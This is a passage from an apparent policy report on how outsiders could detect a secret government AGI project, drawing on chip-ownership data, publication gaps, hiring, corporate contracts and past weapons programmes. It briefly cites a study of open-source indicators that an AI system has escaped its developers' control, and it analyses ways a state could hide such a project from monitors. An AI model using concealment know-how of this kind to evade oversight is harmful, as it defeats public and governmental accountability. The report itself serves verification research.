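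Huawei's output is still fairly small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Nvidia made all of the 34 million H100-equivalents that the trend implies for this year, Huawei would make under 1.4 million. But a 10% error in that figure would hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and estimates that rest on press reports could easily be off by more. Huawei's growth is limited mainly by its access to foreign high-bandwidth memory. Without it, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could be around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. If China made enough of its own memory, outsiders would lose one of the few supplier records they could compare with Huawei's output.

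Epoch AI also puts all mainland Chinese buyers in one category, so its accounts don't show which companies own the 1.12 million. Adding the median estimate for smuggling gives about 1.8 million H100-equivalents in the whole country at the end of 2025. That total is the limit for a secret Chinese project, and it includes the chips that companies such as ByteDance use for their own business.

Counting chips by location doesn't help much with this. Epoch AI's newer estimates, which use customs records, put 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. The Chinese share is close to the 9% implied by combined ownership and smuggling figures for the end of 2025, which somewhat supports the national total. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters, which come from Epoch AI's data, as lower bounds because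 China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

### Owners and users

The accounts would miss a project completely if it used chips that already had an owner. Epoch AI tracks who owns chips, not who uses them, so it attributes rented chips to the cloud company. OpenAI runs one of the largest AI projects in the world but has no row in the table above, because the chips it uses are mostly counted under Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Epoch AI says that Anthropic also rents most of its compute.

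A government could rent chips in the same way, or requisition them from a company under its control. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents is 2% of what Google owns. Google divides its chips between its own AI laboratory, its other products and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI can't say which of those uses is the largest. If that 2% moved to a secret project, each owner's share wouldn't change, and neither would the number of unattributed chips.

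States can do this abroad too. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. Any count of chips by owner or location would correctly have left these out of China's total.

In November 2026 the United States extended its licensing rules to chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*. American officials learn more about who will use the chips from licence applications, but they generally keep the applications confidential. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Journalists wouldn't see those customer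 records either, unless a case came to court or somebody leaked them.

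## What do hiring, publishing and travel reveal about a hidden team?

A secret project needs skilled people as well as chips, and those people usually have a public record of papers, jobs and conference talks before they join. In the best-known case where someone used such a record to infer a secret weapons programme, the clue was that researchers had stopped publishing.

### Flerov and the missing fission papers

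In December 1938 physicists discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus in two. By spring 1939 several groups had shown that each split releases neutrons, which can split more nuclei, so a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb seemed possible. In 1940 two young Soviet physicists, Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak, found that uranium nuclei occasionally split on their own.

Soviet nuclear research largely stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941. Flerov, by then in the air force, kept looking for fission papers in foreign journals, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to ask for a bomb project. According to Abraham Pais's summary of the letter in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* (1990), Flerov had noticed that recent American, British and German journals didn't mention fission at all, and he complained that officials had ignored his earlier letters.

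His reasoning went roughly like this:

1. Strong groups in all three countries had been working on fission, one of the most exciting subjects in physics.
2. They had stopped publishing on it. Nobody in America had even responded to Flerov's own discovery, which the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin remembered as another clue, according to JF Ptak Science Books.
3. So many people wouldn't lose interest at once, so they were probably withholding their results.
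4. Physicists in wartime would withhold fission results if the work could lead to a weapon, so their governments were probably building one.

Flerov was right about the Americans, but his conclusion doesn't follow from the silence in the journals. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, traces how that silence came about. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, tried to persuade physicists outside the dictatorships to hold back their papers. The plan collapsed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, partly because it doubted that everyone else would keep to the agreement. Once the war began that September, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld anything with a possible military use. American physicists followed in June 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send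 fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. Within a few weeks the committee had complete control over what appeared, without any government involvement.

Physicists began withholding papers as a precaution more than a year before the US government committed to building a bomb. American journals in 1942 could have looked just as empty if the government had decided against one. The precaution worked for years. In January and March 1941, Glenn Seaborg's team sent the *Physical Review* two letters about the element later named plutonium, and the journal printed them in April 1946, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024).

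The physicists might also have moved to other war work, as Soviet physicists had. Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised Flerov's discovery, spent August to December 1941 protecting warships from magnetic mines, according to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025). An American who noticed that Kurchatov's group had gone quiet, and reasoned as Flerov did, would have wrongly inferred that there was a Soviet bomb project. Stalin approved new work on uranium only on 28 September 1942, according to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*.

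The silence also couldn't show how far anyone had got. Flerov thought both the Germans and the Anglo-Americans were working on a bomb (Linda Hall Library). The Germans were, but their project began to stall that same year and had effectively ended by 1943.

Flerov's famous letter may not have changed much. The open clue was real, but he wrote 22 months after American physicists had begun their censorship. Kovalchuk and colleagues report that spies had been sending Moscow classified information about foreign bomb research since the autumn of 1941, about six months before the letter. It's unclear whether Stalin ever saw it (Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*), though Golovin believed it may have played some role.

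### Running the test on AI researchers

Flerov relied on his own sense of who ought to be publishing. An outsider could now do this more carefully with a free index of scientific papers such as OpenAlex:

1. List the authors whose work matters most for training large models, with their employers and usual co-authors.
2. Count each author's papers year by year, and note any change of employer.
3. Use earlier years to work out what share of active authors normally stops publishing.
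4. Look for colleagues who fall silent together in greater numbers than that rate explains.

A list of researchers to track would be long but manageable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also proposes tracking key experts to confirm that they aren't working on covert national projects. Both proposals are meant for governments, which could interview the researchers, while an outsider would have to rely mostly on published papers.

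The test takes time because good researchers often go months without publishing. If an author averages two papers a year, and they appear at random, the chance of a gap is:

Chance of no papers = e^(−2 × length of the gap in years)

That is 37% for six months, 14% for a year and 2% for two years. In practice, papers bunch around conference deadlines, so a window shorter than a year would be almost useless.

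A group that stops publishing is more informative than one person who does. Suppose that 15% of the authors on the list publish nothing in a typical year. In a laboratory with 20 of these authors, we would expect three to publish nothing. The chance that ten or more would do so independently is about one in 4,000, so among 250 such laboratories it would happen about once in 16 years. An outsider who found ten colleagues publishing nothing could be fairly sure that they had a shared reason, though it might only be that they had joined a start-up that doesn't publish.

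The total number of silent authors would be much less useful, because stricter companies could raise it by about as much as a secret project. If 15% of 5,000 authors are normally silent, the total is 750. It would rise to about 1,005 if 300 of the 5,000 joined a secret project, and to 1,000 if there were no project but stricter companies pushed the normal rate to 20%. Names also cause errors, because many Chinese researchers have identical names in Latin letters and an index may credit a silent author with somebody else's papers.

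No published study seems to have run this test on Chinese or American AI researchers. The closest is probably *The Public AI Research Portfolio of China's Security Forces*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It examined papers with co-authors from the Chinese military, the armed police or the Ministry of Public Security. The number of papers on all topics was falling, but the number on AI kept rising, which is the opposite of what Flerov saw. Still, an organisation's total could rise even if its best 50 people stopped publishing. The overwhelming majority of the AI papers were in Chinese, so an outsider who checked only the big English-language conferences would have missed most of them.

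The papers researchers still publish can also be informative. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* compared published research with the goals in a 2017 government plan, which named general AI as a key to leading the world in AI. China announced that goal openly, so papers on general AI are not a sign of a hidden project.

### Why silence is a weaker clue now

In 1939 physicists got credit and money by publishing. Joliot's group feared that it would struggle to pay for its work on nuclear power if others published first. AI companies, however, often have an incentive not to publish, because a published method helps their competitors.

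OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition as well as safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and made it harder to get approval to publish. Private laboratories also have unreleased models that outsiders may not know about. A policy like DeepMind's could make hundreds of colleagues go quiet at the same time, which is the pattern the test is meant to detect.

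*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that industry-funded papers grew from less than 2% of the total in 2015 to more than 11% in 2020, and then declined. It suggests companies may be turning to their own channels. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) also found a falling share of papers with industry authors at five AI conferences. The papers companies still publish at those conferences describe their methods more fully than academic papers do, perhaps because the material no longer gives the companies an advantage.

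Changing jobs also affects what people publish. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026) summarises a study by Jurowetzki and colleagues of 143,000 AI researchers between 2000 and 2021. Researchers increasingly moved from universities to industry, and the longer they spent there, the less novel and less cited their work became. A university scientist who stops publishing has most likely taken a better-paid job.

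A lack of papers can even mean that there is nothing to publish, since a state laboratory with failing models would publish as little as one with excellent models. In 2015 John Ioannidis, who studies the quality of research, was the first to publicly question the lack of peer-reviewed studies from Theranos, a blood-testing start-up whose data turned out to be fraudulent. He has since applied the same kind of scrutiny to AI. His team listed all 317 AI companies that had reached a value of $1 billion between 1998 and 2025, then searched for papers with one of their researchers as first or last author, according to an article quoted by Roughly Daily.

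People also disappear for political reasons. Hvylya's *China's top weapons scientists vanish as PLA reckons with combat failures* relays a newspaper column about the disappearance of five senior Chinese weapons specialists, among them a fighter designer and a nuclear weapons expert. The columnist, Miles Yu, interprets it as the dismantling of China's military-technical leadership. The evidence is thin and Yu may be wrong, but anyone who assumed that missing weapons scientists must be working on a secret weapon could be badly misled.

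A halt in publishing would be stronger evidence at a university or public institute, where careers still depend on papers, than at a company. If a dozen language-model specialists at one university stopped publishing for two years but kept their posts and went on hiring, it would be hard to find a commercial explanation. A careful government could avoid this gap by letting them publish minor results. Breit's committee did this in 1940, when it approved papers it considered harmless.

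*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which considers how governments could enforce limits on AI research, expects monitoring published work to help against people who break the rules openly. To find covert projects, it suggests using whistleblowers, financial intelligence on hiring and chip rentals, and interviews with researchers and those close to them. Of these, journalists can use only whistleblowers and interviews.

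### Travel limits

In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might give away confidential information, or that Washington might detain an executive to use in negotiations. Anyone who did go had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. Soon after, *The Information* reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Chinese company that developed the R1 model, could not travel freely, and that its parent company was holding some of their passports.

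These reports are good evidence that officials and employers considered the researchers' knowledge valuable, but poor evidence of a secret project. DeepSeek was publishing its models' weights and detailed papers at the time, which made it one of the more open developers. Passport controls in China also apply to many people outside sensitive technology. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that local authorities were collecting schoolteachers' passports.

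An outsider could look for travel limits by checking who has a paper at a foreign conference but doesn't turn up to present it. Visa problems would explain many absences, though. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, added a second site in Mexico City in 2025 partly because some attendees had trouble getting into the host country.

The restrictions also became known through people familiar with them, not through public documents. Such restrictions would be more suspicious if they suddenly applied to staff at an institute with no commercial secrets, especially if those staff had also stopped publishing.

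### Job advertisements and CVs

A large team has to recruit, and recruiting is hard to hide completely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how open sources might reveal an AI system that has escaped its developers' control, lists unusual shifts in a laboratory's public hiring as an indicator. This indicator also applies to secret projects. For example, a laboratory that says it is building chatbots but advertises for people who can design secure, isolated facilities deserves closer scrutiny.

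The most thorough use of job advertisements to map secret work is probably *The Washington Post*'s *Top Secret America* (2010), a two-year investigation by Dana Priest and William Arkin. American job advertisements usually say when a position requires a security clearance (official permission to see classified information). Priest and Arkin combined job descriptions with contracts, property records and company websites, and the *Post* required at least two public records for every entry in its online database. For the articles, they also interviewed hundreds of current and former officials and executives.

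The *Washington Post* counted 1,271 government organisations and 1,931 companies doing top-secret work on counterterrorism, homeland security and intelligence, at about 10,000 locations across the United States. An estimated 854,000 people held top-secret clearances. The *Post* showed the database to the government before publication and removed some entries after one agency objected.

Public records can reveal where much secret work happens and which companies do it, but they rarely reveal what the work is. An AGI project would have been one of 10,000 locations on the list, and a team of 1,000 would have been about 0.1% of the people with top-secret clearances. So a clearance requirement alone is very weak evidence of such a project.

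A job advertisement is a better indicator when it combines requirements that rarely appear together. A few years ago, hardly any government jobs called for both a top-secret clearance and experience keeping training runs going on tens of thousands of GPUs. But the American military now uses commercial models on classified networks, so AI companies have an ordinary reason to hire people with both.

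CVs sometimes reveal details that job advertisements omit. In June 2013, after Edward Snowden's first leaks about the NSA, newspapers published the names of several of the agency's programmes, including MAINWAY, MARINA and NUCLEON. Christopher Soghoian, a technologist at the American Civil Liberties Union, pointed out that people had put such names on their public LinkedIn profiles. One profile listed all three, along with TRAFFICTHIEF, DISHFIRE and many other code names, as tools its owner could use. In 2015 the activist group Transparency Toolkit published a searchable collection of more than 27,000 profiles of people connected with intelligence work.

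The method depends on already knowing a code name. In 2013 the first ones came from leaks and earlier reporting, and the CVs then supplied more. The profiles showed that these systems existed and that analysts needed to know how to use them, but a reader can learn little about what a system does from a name like TRAFFICTHIEF. If a secret AI programme had never leaked, an outsider would have no code name to search for. The method is also much weaker in China, where LinkedIn closed its last local service in 2023.

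### The lithography laboratory in Shenzhen

China has recently run a secret technology project with many of the features that outsiders would look for. The Dutch company ASML has never sold its extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits on chips, to customers in China. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a team in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. It was producing EUV light but hadn't yet made working chips.

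The story combines information from insiders with open records:

| What Reuters reported | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The prototype was in Shenzhen, and the team completed it in early 2025 | Two people with knowledge of the project |
| Recruits from ASML worked under false names and carried matching identity cards | Two people |
| Huawei helped to coordinate companies and institutes with thousands of engineers | Three people |
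| The government wanted working chips by 2028 | Two people |
| From 2019, China offered semiconductor experts abroad signing bonuses starting at 3–5 million yuan ($420,000–700,000) | Government policy documents |
| An optics institute in Changchun offered "uncapped" salaries to lithography researchers | The institute's website |
| A team under ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight EUV patents in 18 months | Patent filings |
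| Sellers in China were still auctioning older ASML machines in October 2025 | Alibaba's auction site |

Someone who had found all the open records before Reuters published its story could have correctly concluded that China was spending heavily on EUV research and hiring people who knew ASML's technology, but China's wish to make its own advanced chips was already public. None of these records pointed to a building in Shenzhen or showed that a prototype worked. Those details came from people who knew about the project.

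The publication test would also have worked poorly, because some of the scientists were still filing patents. The recruiters favoured engineers who had recently retired from ASML, because they had valuable knowledge and fewer professional constraints. It isn't unusual for a retired engineer to stop appearing at conferences or updating a CV. European privacy laws also limit ASML's ability to track former employees, and the false names would have made it hard to trace them to the laboratory.

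Two ASML employees in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. Recruiting people directly leaves no advertisement for outsiders to find, but everyone who declines knows that somebody is hiring. A reporter looking for a secret AI team might therefore learn more from researchers who turned down an offer than from any database of papers.

To reduce the risk of leaks from the people it hired, Huawei kept its semiconductor teams apart so that few employees knew the scope of the work, restricted phones on the more sensitive teams, and barred many staff from going home during the working week.

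When ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology, the Shenzhen team had already finished its prototype with the help of former ASML employees. Fouquet may still prove right about commercial production, since the prototype's optics lag well behind ASML's and people close to the project think 2030 is a more realistic date for working chips.

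## Could a government work secretly inside companies that already exist?

The simplest way for a government to hide an AGI project would be to put it inside a company that already has the chips, electricity and researchers. Satellite images and permits would show nothing new, and records of chip ownership would still list the hardware under the company's name. Outsiders would have to rely on contracts, company accounts, lawsuits, changes in how the company releases its models, and employees who talk.

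### Contracts, restricted teams, secrecy orders and nationalisation

*America's Superintelligence Project*, by Jeremie and Edouard Harris, discusses whether the United States should nationalise its leading AI laboratories or contract them to support government research. A government could also use less formal arrangements, some of which would leave very few written records.

Under a classified contract, the government pays a company for work that only employees with security clearances may see. In June 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI for prototypes of frontier AI, but it would leave a similar classified agreement out of its contract announcements.

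A company can also set up a restricted research team that hides its results from colleagues and shares them with a government agency. If the team uses the company's own money and computers, there may be no government contract to find.

Since 1951 the US patent office has been able to impose a secrecy order, a legal command not to disclose an invention, on a patent application if an agency thinks publication would harm national security. In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received an order for a cipher device he had designed. He and his university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within two months. These orders apply only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, and AI companies often keep their best methods as trade secrets instead.

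Nationalisation would be the hardest to conceal, because the state would have to pay the owners, and unhappy owners go to court. When President Truman seized the American steel industry in April 1952, the companies' lawyers went to a judge the same night.

### The cryptography episode of December 2026

The closest recent example concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps internet traffic and payments private. The NSA breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, so it has a strong interest in any new weakness.

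In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies said they promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The statement doesn't mention a pause in research.

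The reports of a pause rely on unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* story, which said that the NSA had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this work and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates closely with the agency. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, two people told Reuters that Google had paused too, and one of them said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. VandeHei (2026) also reports the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* but says it is unclear whether all the companies agreed.

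The story came out over a single week:

| Date (2026) | What became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | OpenAI had recently paused work on possible breakthroughs in cryptography | The Information, a news outlet |
| 2 December | Unnamed American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use | The NSA and two other federal bodies |
| 3 December | The NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | *The New York Times*, citing unnamed people |
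| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries | The two companies |
| 6 December | Google had paused too, and the NSA was considering new restrictions | Reuters, citing unnamed people |
| 6 December | The government and the companies had been talking privately since the summer | VandeHei, without naming sources |

These reports may share sources, so they may not independently confirm the pause. The closest to an on-the-record confirmation came from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said on a podcast that the government had correctly decided that it gets to determine "who sees what when", but he did not say that the NSA had asked for a pause. The joint statement approvingly cites a cryptographer's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

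If the talks began in the summer, the secret lasted between ten weeks and five and a half months. There is no sign that anyone found it through open-source indicators. Insiders presumably gave reporters the first details, and the government then disclosed the discoveries itself because other organisations had to change their encryption. Officials running a secret AGI project would have no similar reason to tell the public.

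*As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) had already reported in August that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures and that lawmakers had criticised its "ad-hoc" approach. So the public could know that there were private dealings, but not that they included code-breaking.

The official notices were also inconsistent. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two from 2 December. In one, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, the NSA and two other bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. Comparing notices from different agencies takes little effort, and a mismatch like this gives reporters something specific to ask about.

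If Anthropic really had been in a holding pattern since October, counting its papers would not have revealed it, because the company was still announcing cryptography results almost two months later. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on encryption standards built for the quantum era. According to the joint statement, Anthropic's recent papers on this kind of cryptography are unrelated to the weaknesses the companies reported.

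### Unreleased models

A secret team inside a company would work with models that customers can't use. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes slows them down, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime" but doesn't name any of the models. If the report is right, the government caused some delays that look like business decisions.

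Outsiders could look for unusually long gaps between a model's training and its release. But they usually don't know when training ended, and a company may hold a model back because it is expensive to run, unsafe or disappointing. A model that a company announces but never releases deserves more attention, though the reason is still probably commercial.

Changes in access are easier to measure. OpenAI and Anthropic say they are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography. Anyone with a subscription could ask a model the same technical questions every week and record how often it refuses. A sudden rise in refusals on one subject would suggest the company had become worried about it, but wouldn't show whether a government had asked for the change.

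The NSA is reportedly considering restrictions that would bring the companies closer to a restricted research team. People in the AI industry would need government clearances for sensitive cryptography work, and the agency would see significant findings first. Reuters couldn't establish whether the NSA intends these as formal requirements or who would enforce them. The restrictions would apply only to cryptography, and so far the agency has reportedly asked companies to stop work, whereas a national AGI project would direct their work. But cleared staff and early government access would be useful for either purpose.

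### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. According to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office, and with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. Its stated purpose is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, and Trump said it would consult consumers, religious organisations and companies.

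*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first official meeting, on 15 October. The members adopted a charter that gives them until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, and agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. They did not discuss any new laws or rules. Michael will build a system for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton will help run a working group on the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight that six AI companies signed in September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the terms.

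These facts describe a coordinating body, and none suggests that the Force is building a model. But the Force does give the head of American intelligence and a senior Pentagon official regular contact with the companies, which a secret project would also need. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, but offers no direct evidence.

The Force's name is also poor evidence of its aims, because in September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents, websites and job titles. Searches of budgets or job advertisements for the old term will now miss some ordinary AI programmes.

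This order renamed the Pentagon's main AI office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website now lists only two officials, while earlier versions named more. Spokespersons would not say who runs Maven, the military's main AI software platform. A government trying to hide a new programme might well remove such details, but offices often redesign their websites after a reorganisation, and a source told Vincent that several senior posts were unfilled.

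### Budgets, contracts and company accounts

A secret project that used a company's computers might still have to pay for them. At the $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour that Denain and Wu assumed, renting 100,000 H100s would cost $1.3–2.6 billion a year. The United States publishes only a total for its national intelligence programme, which was $76.5 billion in 2024, and the rent would be about 2–3% of that. The total had risen by $4.8 billion in a year, and outsiders could not have known whether a project like this was part of the increase.

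Contract records are more useful when companies compete. In 2021 the NSA chose Amazon for a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion without announcing it. Microsoft, the losing bidder, challenged the decision at the Government Accountability Office, which is how reporters learned of the contract. If the government had approached Amazon alone, there would have been no losing bidder to challenge the award.

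Securities filings sometimes reveal secret work because companies have to tell investors about large gains and losses. In January 2025 Lockheed Martin reported $1.7 billion of losses on classified programmes in a single quarter, without saying what it was building. American companies also have to disclose when one customer provides at least 10% of their revenue, though they don't have to name the customer.

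A very large company could avoid both kinds of disclosure. Even $2.6 billion is less than 1% of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported for 2024. American law also excuses a company from some accounting rules when it acts on a written national-security directive, which the director of national intelligence has had the power to issue since 2006.

### Would staff and investors keep quiet?

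Many people who want a state-led American project argue for it openly. *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, proposes "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris discuss secrecy in more detail and doubt that existing laboratories could provide it.

Their interviews suggest that a large share of researchers at the leading American laboratories are Chinese nationals. The two think foreign governments have almost certainly penetrated all of these companies, and they call Silicon Valley gossip a surprisingly reliable guide to the next advance in AI. One researcher told them of a running joke that the researcher's employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Most of this evidence is anonymous, and they have a reason to stress the leaks because they want the government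 to spend much more on security. They also quote a former researcher who said that laboratories were cracking down on staff they suspected of talking to the government. Companies evidently try to control what their employees say, but don't always succeed.

Google's experience with Project Maven supports the view that staff would talk. In September 2017 the company began helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google was a subcontractor, so the main contract was in another company's name. Employees discussed the work on internal mailing lists, and the press reported it in March 2018. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, around a dozen resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

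But large companies can also keep a secret for years. The NSA programme PRISM, which collected customers' data from American internet companies, started with Microsoft in 2007 and eventually covered nine companies. The public learned of it only in 2013, when Snowden leaked documents. Yahoo had fought the government's demands in a secret court, and an appeal court published its ruling in 2009 with the company's name blacked out. Outsiders could see that a company had lost, but they couldn't confirm which one until 2013.

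PRISM needed only a few employees at each company, and the law forbade them to talk about it. Most of the Google staff who worked on Maven had no legal duty to keep it secret. A secret AGI project would probably need hundreds of researchers, as a commercial laboratory does, but the government could impose on them the same legal penalties that protected PRISM.

Staff excluded by a new clearance requirement would know that something had changed. At a laboratory where 450 people work on a subject and a third are foreign nationals who can't get a clearance, the rule would move 150 people to other work. If several left the laboratory together, their CVs and departure announcements would show the departures, though probably not the reason.

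Foreign investors are less likely to notice. Funds from Qatar and Abu Dhabi own shares in Anthropic and OpenAI respectively, but shareholders with small stakes don't normally see research plans. However, American rules require a company to declare foreign ownership before it can do classified work, and sometimes to limit the foreign owners' influence through a special board or a security agreement. A company that sells shares to the public may have to describe such an agreement in its filings.

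Jeremie and Edouard Harris conclude that a national project needs a new data centre with security built in from the start, possibly on a gigawatt scale. Outsiders can see construction of that size, so a government that followed this advice would lose the main benefit of hiding inside an existing company. Without such a site, it could hide the project from its own public, but foreign spies might find out. The Harrises argue that China's government may at times know more about OpenAI's latest advances than the American government does, so it might also know more about a secret American project than American voters would.

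### State ties in Chinese company records

Chinese companies are less able to refuse government requests. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and keep what they learn about it secret. Even so, many links between the state and AI companies appear in public documents.

Some government stakes in companies are listed in company registers. In April 2021 an investor owned by state bodies took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Reporters found the change in the business register a few months later. Local governments also advertise their investments. In March 2025 state-backed funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, a developer now called Z.ai.

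Military purchasing records can also link a company to the state, but they are easy to misread. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the Chinese military and organisations connected to it. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a military supplier can use them without asking the company, and a notice that mentions DeepSeek may not be evidence of what the company's staff are doing.

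Jeremie and Edouard Harris suggest that China's announced infrastructure investments, about $250 billion after adjusting for price levels, could be the first step in a nationally coordinated strategy for superintelligence. But China announced these investments openly, and they would also make sense as ordinary industrial policy.

State shareholdings and state-appointed directors are so common in China that they are weak evidence of a secret project. A sudden change would be stronger evidence, such as a state body taking control of a laboratory that then stopped selling its models. Foreign researchers might miss even that, because China has restricted their access to company registers and tender notices.

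## How long did secret weapons programmes stay hidden, and what exposed them?

Nobody has publicly exposed a secret national AGI project, so there is no direct evidence of how long one would stay hidden. The closest substitute is the history of secret weapons programmes. A programme's detection lag is the time between its start and its exposure. Most programmes have one lag for foreign governments and another for the public, because governments tend to find out first and may keep what they learn secret.

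| Programme | Start | A rival or outside government knew | The public knew | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1942 | By 1943 (Soviet Union) | August 1945 | Soviet spies; then the US government's own announcement |
| Dimona reactor, Israel | 1955 | 1960 (United States) | December 1960 | A businessman and a visiting scientist; then press leaks |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 1973 | 1989 (Britain) | 1992 | A defector; then the Russian president's admission |
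| Uranium enrichment, Iraq | 1982 | 1991 | 1991 | A defector and UN inspectors, after a lost war |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 | By 2002 | August 2002 | An exile group; then commercial satellite images |
| Reactor at Al Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2007 (Israel) | 2007–08 | Stolen photographs; then an Israeli air raid |
| Missile silo fields, China | 2020 | Unknown | June 2021 | Independent researchers with commercial images |

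The table leaves out partners, such as Britain in the Manhattan Project and France at Dimona. The median lag for the public is five years, but it depends on the start dates chosen. It rises to six years if Iran's programme is dated from 1985, when secret work on centrifuges began, and falls to three if Israel's is dated from 1958, when digging started at Dimona.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project's contractors employed 125,310 people in June 1944, the busiest month, and writers usually quote that figure. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) uses a once-secret personnel report to estimate that contractors hired about 485,000 people up to August 1945, or one in every 250 Americans. The total is far larger than the peak because turnover was very high. Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, lost about 20% of its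 construction workers every month, and Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, lost 17%.

At least 360,000 of those people must have left before the war ended, since the project never employed more than about 125,000 at once. They took home what they had seen, but most workers did not know what the project was making, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*.

The bomb cost $2 billion, less than 1% of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the war. The B-29 bomber cost more, about $3 billion, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. The spending still attracted attention. In 1943 a Senate committee on waste in war spending, led by Harry Truman, asked about the huge construction site at Hanford. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, asked Truman to drop the matter, and Truman did. He learned the details only in April 1945, after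 becoming president.

Many accounts repeat that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of all the electricity generated in the United States. The claim comes from the 1987 autobiography of Kenneth Nichols, the project's district engineer, and it is wrong. Reed, in *Kilowatts to Kilotons*, compared the site's busiest month, August 1945, with average national generation:

200 million kWh ÷ 22,700 million kWh ≈ 0.9%

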